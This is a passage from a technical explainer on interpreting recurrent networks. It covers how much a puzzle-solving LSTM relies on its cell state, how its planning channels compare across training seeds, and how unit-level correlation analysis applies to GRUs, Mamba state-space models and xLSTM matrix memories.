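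The network relied less on its cell state $c$ than on its hidden state. Replacing the cell state with its average at the start of every step made the network solve 21% fewer puzzles, whereas doing the same to the hidden state left it unable to solve any. Most information from earlier steps passed through the recurrent weights applied to the hidden state. Checking how much a network depends on $c$ is therefore worthwhile before ranking its cells by $c$.

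The researchers examined four more networks trained from different random starts. They automatically labelled a channel if its AUC for predicting a future movement was above 0.95, trying different shifts and both signs. Each of the five networks, including the original, had 28 to 38 such channels, with 21 to 31 for boxes and 6 to 8 for the agent. This comparison didn't require channel indices to match across networks.

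Because any one movement is planned on only a few squares, an AUC of 0.95 can occur alongside a low Pearson correlation. On the original network, the automatic labels for box and agent channels agreed only moderately with the manual ones (F1 score of 74%). Similar patterns in the weights between channels are better evidence that the networks plan in the same way. In all five networks, the weights extend a planned path one square at a time, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

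These results may depend on the game's grid and the shared weights. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that other designs, including an ordinary LSTM, might learn a different algorithm.

### GRUs, state-space models and matrix memories

In a GRU, the hidden state is both the memory and the output of the layer:

$$ h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot\tilde h_t , $$

where $z_t$ is a vector of gate values and $\tilde h_t$ holds proposed values between −1 and 1. The gates again act on each entry separately, so its units are as distinct as an LSTM's, and their order and signs are just as arbitrary. With no output gate, a unit's correlation applies directly to the value the readout receives.

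A GRU's state stays between −1 and 1 because each new value is an average of two numbers in that range. An LSTM's cell can count upwards in equal steps, but a GRU has to fit all its counts into that range. Storing depths 0 to 50 in one unit would leave at most 0.04 between neighbouring depths. This probably contributed to the GRUs' lower accuracy on long bracket strings. A GRU unit can also match a signal without storing anything. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* found that the first GRU layer in the text models hardly used its previous state.

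State-space models are recurrent networks whose state update is linear. In the simplest versions, the update matrix is fixed, so one can rotate the state freely. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, instead gives each entry its own decay rate. For one channel with input $x_t$ and state entries $s_{n,t}$, the update is

$$ s_{n,t} = e^{\Delta_t A_n}\,s_{n,t-1} + \Delta_t B_{n,t}\,x_t , \qquad y_t = \sum_n C_{n,t}\,s_{n,t} . $$

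Here $A_n$ is a learned negative number, while $\Delta_t$, $B_{n,t}$ and $C_{n,t}$ depend on the input. The exponential is between 0 and 1 and works like a forget gate. Rotating two entries with different values of $A_n$ would mix a slower memory with a faster one, so the separate entries are meaningful. This distinction disappears when the values are the same, because the entries then decay together. Mamba-2, a later version, uses one decay factor for all the entries in a group.

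The order of entries is less arbitrary in Mamba than in an LSTM. The standard starting values of $A_n$ are −1, −2, −3 and so on, so an entry's position initially determines how fast it forgets relative to the others in its channel. After training, one can compare entries with similar decay rates across networks. An entry's sign is still arbitrary, because negating both $B_{n,t}$ and $C_{n,t}$ flips it without changing the output.

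The number of entries makes chance matches a bigger problem. The smallest Mamba language model that Gu and Dao released has 24 layers, each with 1,536 channels of 16 entries, or about 590,000 entries. With an effective sample size of 105, the highest correlation typically found by chance would rise from 0.29 for 256 cells to about 0.45 for this model.

xLSTM, a 2024 extension of the LSTM from a group that includes Hochreiter, has two kinds of memory. One keeps a separate value and separate gates for each cell, so the argument for ordinary LSTM cells still applies. The other stores a matrix:

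$$ M_t = f_t M_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{\top} . $$

The vector $v_t$ is the content to store, and $k_t$ is a key for retrieving it. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are single numbers that apply to the whole matrix. To read the memory, the network multiplies the matrix by a query vector $q_t$. It then divides by a number that depends on the query and the stored keys, and applies an output gate to each entry of the result.

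Rotating the keys and queries by the same matrix $Q$ turns the memory into $M_tQ^{\top}$, and reading from it gives

$$ (M_tQ^{\top})(Qq_t) = M_tq_t . $$

The divisor doesn't change either, so the output is exactly the same. If the network computes its keys and queries with unrestricted weight matrices, those matrices can absorb the rotation, and training does not favor one version over another.

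Rotation does, however, change a single matrix entry's correlation with the target. Suppose one entry in a row equals the target and the next holds an unrelated signal of equal variance. Their correlations with the target are 1 and 0, but a 45-degree rotation makes both 0.71. The best single-entry correlation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

The entries of $M_tq_t$ are better candidates for correlation because the rotation leaves them unchanged and the output gate acts on each one separately. They vary with the query as well as the memory, so to track only what the memory stores, one can read it with the same query at every step, such as the key the network computes for a particular word, and correlate each entry of the result with the target.
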